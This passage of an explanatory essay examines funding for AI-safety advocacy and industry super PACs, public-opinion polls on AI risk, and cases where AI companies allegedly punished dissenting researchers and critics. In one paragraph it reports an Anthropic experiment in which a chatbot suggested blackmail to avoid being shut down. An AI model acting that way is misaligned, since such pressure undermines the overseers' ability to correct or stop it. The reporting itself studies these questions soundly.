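More recently the movement has turned to the general public. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce online material about AI safety since 2025 and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. It can afford this because Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established creators. When the Inquirer reported on it, the 2025 and 2026 videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views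 in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a *SciShow* episode it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

Paid creators don't necessarily adopt their funders' views. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, set firmer conditions. It required creators to devote 60 per cent of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses as well as catastrophe.

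Creators also have their own reason to exaggerate. Drew Spartz runs a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, but few people watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

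### The industry's super PACs

The industry's supporters have put their money mainly into elections. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC devoted to AI, started in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidate. The group's main donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations weren't strictly OpenAI's money.

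The committee wants one light set of federal rules in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, because Palantir sells software to the federal immigration police. Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's donors, had co-founded Palantir. The advertisements did not argue that AI regulation would eliminate jobs or help China, but an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, made that argument in a $10 million campaign for a national policy.

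By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to its own committees for state elections. David Sacks has also started an AI super PAC since leaving the White House, according to the Inquirer.

Election advertisements like those against Bores can change who sits in Congress without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Even if the candidate under attack wins, the advertisements also show other legislators that supporting a safety bill may hurt them politically.

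### Anthropic pays for the case for regulation

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. The group is unrelated to the London firm that polled for Politico.

This gift differs from the philanthropists' grants because a frontier company was paying for a campaign to regulate its own industry. According to the capture theory, a company would do this if it expected the rules to hurt its rivals more. The group campaigns for export controls on advanced chips, which would protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese competitors. But it also campaigns for transparency rules that bind Anthropic, and against federal laws that would cancel state rules without replacing them.

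The early advertisements from the group Anthropic funded had little to do with extinction. They praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for protecting children online and Senator Pete Ricketts for keeping chips from China. The group evidently did not think fear of catastrophe was the best way to win votes for regulation.

| Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Georgetown research centre, 2019 | $55 million |
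| Open Philanthropy | RAND, 2023 | More than $15 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute, 2021 | About $665 million in cryptocurrency |
| Future of Life Institute | Online creators, from 2025 | $100,000 a month planned |
| Donors to Leading the Future | Elections, raised in 2025 | $125 million |
| Meta | State elections, by February 2026 | About $65 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, February 2026 | $20 million |

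Philanthropists who fear AI have given large sums over many years, mostly for research and institutions, but opponents of strict regulation started far ahead in direct campaign spending.

### An "existential risk industry"?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, calculated in 2023 that a few donors linked to effective altruism had put roughly half a billion dollars into organisations concerned with existential risk. She regards these organisations as an industry that produces fear. Sacks calls it "the Doomer Industrial Complex" and blames it for the public's dislike of AI.

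The critics' best argument is that sources that seem independent may share the same funders. A senator might read a think tank's report on rogue AI, discuss it with an aide, see a poll in which voters demand action and watch a popular video on the subject. If one small group of donors paid for the report, the aide's fellowship, the poll and the video, he may mistake one opinion for four separate reasons to worry, even if nobody involved lied. Some donors who fund such work have also invested in Anthropic, so they aren't independent of the industry either.

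The donors' defenders can answer that advocacy is usually funded this way. Rich people paid for much of the environmental movement, and the companies that oppose AI regulation also pay for think tanks, fellowships and advertisements. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, which is how Weiss-Blatt could add them up. A donor who believes that AI may kill everyone has an obvious reason to spend money on preventing it.

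That is a good defence of the donors' right to spend, but the senator still needs to know how many independent opinions he has heard. He can at least check this for the polls. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute is a campaign group that would like that answer, so the result deserves suspicion, but pollsters with no stake in the matter have found much the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65 per cent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, a view held by majorities of both parties.

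Some people inside or close to the movement have other worries about the money. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, said that money on both sides had polarised the field and that AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

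### Does opinion follow the warnings?

If Sacks is right, public worry should rise after bursts of warnings and campaign spending. This is hard to test because, as Our World in Data points out, few pollsters have repeated the same question about AI over many years. Pew, Quinnipiac and YouGov have each repeated a question often enough to be useful. Pew's figures come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and Quinnipiac's earlier figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a later survey with the same wording.

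| Measure | Earlier | Later | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | ChatGPT spreads; pause letter and extinction statement |
| The same | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | Call to prohibit superintelligence; Claude Mythos; paid creators |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | Layoffs; chatbot lawsuits; call to prohibit superintelligence |
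| The same | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Claude Mythos; Hugging Face break-in; Coxon and Amodei |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43%, November 2023 | 36%, late 2024 | Altman sounds less alarmed |

Small changes between polls can come from sampling error. If two polls each have a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. On that basis, the rises of 14 and 11 points are too large to attribute to sampling error, but the changes of 2 points could easily be chance.

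Either the warnings or ChatGPT could have frightened people enough to cause the jump of 2023. Pew's December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By the following August, millions of people had used it, teachers were complaining that students used it for homework, and Hollywood's writers were on strike partly over AI. Pew didn't ask the question again between that December and the extinction statement in May, so nobody can separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

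The rise in Quinnipiac's figure fits less well. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Amazon announced large cuts in office jobs that many reports linked to AI, parents sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, and Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people on request. The most dramatic catastrophe warnings so far came over the following half year, and the figure did not change. People who were asked about their daily lives apparently responded to things that could happen to them. Fear for one's own job does not fully explain the rise, though, since YouGov found that 35 per cent of workers were worried about losing their jobs to AI in both July 2023 and 2025.

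Paid creators can't explain much of this either. Pew's figure had already reached 52 per cent two years before the Future of Life Institute began funding them, and it has not risen since. The 14-point rise also represents about 36 million American adults, while the *SciShow* episode had 1.8 million views. Even if every view had come from a different American adult, and all of them had changed their minds, the national figure would have moved by only about 0.7 points. Sacks could reply that the older grants mattered more, because they supported the organisations behind the two letters of 2023. That is possible, but ChatGPT is an equally good explanation for that year's rise.

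Fear of extinction in particular may follow the warnings more closely. It fell in 2024, when Altman was talking mostly about benefits, and YouGov's polls suggest that it rose again in 2026, though only among some people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups had heard the same executives, but they probably differed in whom else they listened to, since President Trump was telling his supporters that the danger was a hoax. Pew found a similar split over confidence in the government to regulate AI. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency changed parties, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose by 20 points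 among Democrats.

After the September warnings, YouGov reported rising worry in both *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Opinion about the pace of development seems to have moved less. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view in late September, almost exactly Pew's figure from February. The comparison is rough, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16 per cent did. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75 per cent.

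Even if public worry rose and fell exactly with the warnings, that would not prove the warnings caused it. A more capable model can alarm its makers and the public independently in the same week. Executives and politicians also read polls, and may talk about danger once they know that voters are worried. The effect of a single event can rarely be isolated, either. People surveyed in the second half of September 2026 could have been reacting to Coxon, Amodei, the July break-in or a relative's recent job loss.

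Experiments avoid these problems by choosing at random who sees a message. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became slightly more fearful after reading extinction headlines, so warnings probably have some effect, at least for a few minutes. To learn how long the effect lasts, ControlAI could promote its next video in randomly chosen cities, then ask people there and elsewhere the same question a month later. Leading the Future could do the same with its advertisements.

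## Whose dissent has been suppressed, and by what means

Critics of catastrophe warnings say that talk of extinction sidelines people who study other harms. Many people who warn of catastrophe also complain of being silenced, by AI companies.

*Suppression* here means that someone with power over a speaker punishes them, or threatens to, for what they say. The punishment or threat may be a lost job, a contract that puts pay at risk, a legal demand, a withdrawn grant or exclusion from a meeting where others make decisions. Ordinary disagreement, such as a scientist's harsh published reply to a colleague or an editor's rejection of a weak paper, is not suppression. Ridicule is a borderline case because it can't stop people from speaking but can make others afraid to agree with them.

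"Because" is the hardest part of the definition to prove. Companies almost never say they dismissed someone for an opinion. They give another reason, and outsiders seldom know enough to judge whether it is the real one.

### Two departures from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with five other people, three of them also at Google. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the draft's four criticisms of large language models: training them used a great deal of energy and money, their training data was too vast to check for racist or sexist material, they drew researchers away from other approaches, and their fluent text could easily fool people. Google's search engine already relied on such a model.

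Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked for an explanation and said she would plan to resign after a transition period if there was no further discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). She also wrote an email, printed in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, telling an internal group for women that their reports on diversity were pointless because nobody at Google would be held to account. The next day Google told her it couldn't meet her conditions and accepted her decision to leave. It ended her employment at once, citing the email. Gebru says Google fired her.

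Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, and that its authors had given reviewers only a day. The draft, which had 128 references, mentioned some of that work but argued that such efforts were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". If he was right, Google applied an unusual standard to a paper that criticised an important product. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

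Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, in February 2021. It said she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. She had reportedly used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The two accounts are compatible, since she may have broken Google's rules while collecting that evidence.

The paper still appeared at a conference in March 2021, with one author listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", according to Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. The dispute with Google probably brought it many more readers.

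### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI paid employees partly in equity, a stake in the company that *vested*, or became theirs, over time. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing employees had to sign a *non-disparagement clause*, a contract term forbidding them to criticise the company, or risk losing equity that had already vested. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Some people had only a week to decide whether to sign.

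Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

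Altman apologised within days. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But according to Gizmodo, documents that allowed OpenAI to do so bore his signature and that of Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. This doesn't prove that Altman lied, because chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel any vested equity, and that it released most of them from the clause.

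The clause also misled people outside OpenAI. Suppose that half of a company's departing employees have serious concerns, and that 60 per cent of those would say so publicly if they were free to. Someone who leaves silently then has a 29 per cent chance of being worried (0.2 divided by 0.7). If a clause cuts that 60 per cent to 10, the chance rises to 47 per cent (0.45 divided by 0.95). That is close to the 50 per cent chance before the person left, so their silence is almost worthless as evidence. Because the clause was secret, outsiders would have gone on using the lower figure.

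Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that the company was removing the clauses and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees published an open letter. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to TIME, and six did not give their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

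- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Employees could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

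The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal activity, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated. They said governments knew too little to supervise the companies, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so.

The last principle is the most demanding. A company has good reasons to keep some information secret, including instructions that would help someone misuse a model, and an employee may be wrong about whether other channels have failed. Hilton and colleagues partly answered this objection by accepting that employees should first use an anonymous channel if a proper one existed.

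The letter's list of dangers began with inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and ended with a loss of control that might lead to extinction. Bengio and Hinton endorsed the letter, which cited a statement by more than 250 researchers on biased and inaccurate algorithms. The signatories evidently didn't think that concern about extinction had to displace concern about the other harms.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, credited the company for dropping the non-disparagement clauses. But he said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

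### Dismissals since 2024

OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers that April for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety. He said that he had angered managers by sending board members a memo about OpenAI's poor security, and that the "leak" was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

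In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fired Devin Kim, an engineer who had pressed for safety measures on its chatbot Grok. Kim sued in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegation that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, ignored Musk's instructions on safety testing and fired Kim just before he was due to present on safety. The company did not immediately comment. Kim had recently become president of the Center for AI Safety, and he sued three days before xAI's parent company, SpaceX, was due to go public. He therefore had a public cause to promote and some leverage, although neither makes his account false.

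A safety executive at OpenAI lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that someone in her position can almost never prove retaliation, and that the remaining staff will notice this.

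The most important case began at the end of September 2026, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) connects them with the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate it, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR but gave no further details. He answered that talking to METR was his job.

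Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that OpenAI would break its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its commitment.

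OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that three AI safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. But it did not say publicly what each person had disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether the three were fired for breaking a sensible rule or for annoying their managers.

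Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three employees, the dismissals will make other staff more careful about what they tell evaluators, and external reviewers depend on employees to tell them where to look. In the same week as the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended the White House lunch that produced an accord on internal and external reviews.

### Unwelcome research

A company can influence what its researchers publish without firing anyone. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI employees who worked on the long-term risks of superhuman AI had left within several months. He also described a chilling effect on publishing research about those risks. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and had left by then, but the departures were easy to check.

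In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two economists had left OpenAI because, according to people familiar with the matter, the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo that the company was not only a research institution and should also build solutions to the problems it studied. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research.

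This episode fits the tobacco comparison better than the extinction warnings do, because OpenAI allegedly held back evidence of harm from a product it was selling. But the allegation comes mostly from unnamed sources. An economist who leaves the company can also publish elsewhere, though without its data.

Members of OpenAI's board have faced similar pressure. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a director, co-wrote a paper on costly signals in AI that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. The *New York Times* reported that Altman reprimanded her and told colleagues that the paper endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. His objection was that regulators might take her criticism seriously, though a director does owe a company some loyalty.

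### The subpoenas of 2025

OpenAI has also used the courts to demand information from critics it doesn't employ. In August 2025, as Nathan Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner, a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a *subpoena*, a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that was working on California's SB 53. OpenAI wanted all of his private communications about the bill, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

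Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, received a similar demand. His group had published a critical 50-page report on OpenAI's history (Hayden Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston said that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

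According to the summary site Particle News, at least seven nonprofits reported such subpoenas, and some said they could not get insurance as a result. A small group that receives a subpoena spends time and pays legal fees even if it never hands over a document.

OpenAI explained the subpoenas by pointing to Musk's lawsuit, which sought to stop it from turning into a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with competitors, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. According to The Decoder, he also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards.

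OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether a rival was funding a group that had joined the lawsuit. That doesn't explain why it needed Calvin's messages about a state bill, or why it pursued six groups that had not joined it. Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded them.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career". OpenAI kept him on. In February 2026 it disbanded the small team he led and gave him the title of chief futurist.

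The subpoenas had few visible results. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not replied. SB 53 became law, and a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the subpoenas still worried nonprofit leaders in 2026. OpenAI's charitable foundation was by then worth about $130 billion, so a nonprofit that criticises the company may be criticising a possible donor.

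### Whom whistleblower law protects

Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred companies from punishing some AI workers for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who claims retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons.

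Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited the law's protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft had included contractors and unpaid advisers. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers that a model can escape its test environment might not be protected.

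Those who qualify under SB 53 may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law gives them no right to tell a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. Korbak and his colleagues presumably worked on subjects the law covers, but it would probably not protect a disclosure to METR.

The law also treats dangers unequally. SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Gebru's paper on biased training data would not have met that test, and neither would an objection to an adult chatbot. Employees with such concerns have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers violations of other laws. Kim, for example, argues in his lawsuit that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, because a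 complaint that the company was building something dangerous might not be enough.

Critics of catastrophe warnings have a real grievance on this point. Legislators thinking about catastrophe wrote a law that leaves people who study bias largely unprotected, although nobody used the fear of catastrophe to silence them.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also prevent companies from making employees sign these rights away. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to broaden the proposals before it.

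### Sceptics and the people left out

People who doubt the risk of extinction also complain about the movement's money. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, wrote a paper criticising the field's dominant approach, which they thought rested too much on one set of values and on unreliable forecasts. They reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely for fear of offending donors such as Open Philanthropy. Other colleagues had helped them, and they published the paper anyway.

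Scholars who depend on a few donors may discourage criticism without being asked to, and the donors may never know. Cremer and Kemp did not say that any donor had threatened them, but worry about money nearly suppressed criticism of existential risk research. That supports the critics, although the pressure came from academics, not an AI company.

Yann LeCun's departure from Meta is a weaker example. He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that people at the company would probably prefer him not to tell the world that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. But LeCun and Meta's chief executive both dismiss talk of doom, so the disagreement was about which technology to build. LeCun left voluntarily and soon raised money for his new company.

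Sceptics have more often complained that nobody in power listens to them. The *Nature* editorial of June 2023, which the AI Now Institute reprinted in part, said that talk of doom let a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about AI while others were left out. Amba Kak, the institute's director, said that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

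The guest lists partly support this. Industry representatives were the majority at the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight, and before the Bletchley Park summit more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups signed a letter complaining that the summit had shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI. Because seats at a summit are limited, a government that chose extinction as its theme would naturally invite fewer experts on hiring software. However, the published list of participants included the AI Now Institute itself and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software.

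President Trump's lunch was for the heads of large companies, so a professor who fears human extinction had no more claim to a seat than one who studies bias. Being left out of such a meeting is a real loss of influence, but it is much milder than losing a job. Critics such as Kak, Hanna and Bender could still publish in leading magazines.

### Deniers, cultists and doomers

People on every side of this dispute have called their opponents names. In April 2023 Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the reaction to warnings about AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore an approaching comet, and complained of "denial, mockery, and resignation". The comparison treats scientists who have considered the arguments and rejected them like people who refuse to look through a telescope, even though no one has comparably direct evidence of an AI catastrophe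 to show them.

The risk researcher Seth Baum made a more careful version of the charge in 2018. He warned that companies could promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had done about smoking. This is the reverse of Kayser-Bril's comparison. Baum described this as a possibility and did not claim that all sceptics were insincere.

On the other side, Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay that concern about AI risk had become a cult, with extreme beliefs and behaviour. People can use this label to dismiss any evidence, since a member who argues well only seems more devoted. Founders who want money from Andreessen's firm also have some reason not to voice such concern.

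Even Dario Amodei, himself a frequent target, advised readers to avoid "doomerism" in a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He thought such talk had peaked in 2023 and 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). In his view, people who used religious or science-fiction language and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence had provoked a backlash.

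Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the label lowered the status of people more worried than Amodei without answering them. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, but conceded that some campaigners had made mistakes, such as the 2023 pause letter. He also thought Amodei was wrong to say that the pessimists' argument depends on an AI obsessed with a single goal. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference. A superintelligence with a hundred goals would still need resources that people use, and a single goal is only easier to explain.

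Harlan Stewart of MIRI went further and called the passage part of an industry strategy of never naming critics while "painting them as crazy weirdos". Amodei's vagueness makes it hard for anyone to reply. But he was also making a tactical argument that exaggerated language loses support, which could be true whatever his motives. Mowshowitz was no gentler himself when, a few lines after objecting to "quasi-religious", he applied the word, "except without the quasi", to a remark of Andreessen's.

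Nobody lost a job over any of this, so most of it falls outside the definition of suppression. A label does more harm when the person using it controls money, jobs or policy. A chief executive who calls a position quasi-religious suggests to his staff that holding it may hurt their careers, even if he doesn't intend to. Eight months later, China's foreign ministry accused Amodei himself of fearmongering.

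### Did fear do the silencing?

The companies gave reasons other than the risk of catastrophe for their actions against dissenters. If catastrophe warnings are a means of silencing people, one would expect some company to have told a bias researcher that her work was a luxury when humanity was at stake, or to have fired a critic for endangering the world.

| Case | What the dissenter had criticised or warned of | Means | Company's answer |
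|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Present harms of language models | Departure she calls a dismissal | Weak paper; she had offered to resign |
| Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru | Dismissal | She had copied confidential files |
| Former staff, OpenAI, until 2024 | Any criticism of the company | Contract | Altman said he had not known |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Poor security | Dismissal | He had leaked information |
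| Nonprofits, OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI's restructuring; some backed SB 53 | Subpoena | Possible links to Musk |
| Kim, xAI, 2025 | Lack of safety measures | Dismissal | No immediate comment |
| Safety executive, OpenAI, 2026 | Adult chatbot; risks to children | Dismissal | She had discriminated against a colleague |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Weak commitment to safety | Dismissal | They had mishandled sensitive information |

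None of the companies in these cases publicly accused a dissenter of distracting people from a catastrophe. In most cases the company had an obvious interest in protecting its reputation, its secrets or its position in court. Google's conflict with Gebru came more than two years before the extinction statement, and fear of extinction then played little part in how Google presented its products.

Several of the dissenters were themselves warning of serious danger. These cases don't refute the critics' argument that companies profit from fear, because a company may well welcome general alarm and punish specific complaints. A statement that AI could be dangerous applies to the whole industry and may even flatter the company that makes it, whereas saying that a particular company has poor security or skipped a safety test can lead to a lawsuit or a lost customer. Anthropic could agree with Jacob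 Coxon at little risk because his warning was general.

The table contains only disputes that became public, and it can't show what managers said in private. People who gave up quietly, or never applied for a job, leave no record. Even Geoffrey Hinton felt he had to leave Google to speak freely, although Google had not tried to silence him.

Fear of catastrophe comes closest to silencing dissent when a company uses it to justify secrecy. Google accused Mitchell of mishandling information, and OpenAI accused others of the same in 2024 and 2026. The more dangerous AI models become, the more of such information a company can reasonably call too dangerous to share. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting METR's assessment. The reason may be good, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give it too. Outside evaluators could tell the difference if they saw the full evidence and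 employees felt safe talking to them. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he talked to outside evaluators.
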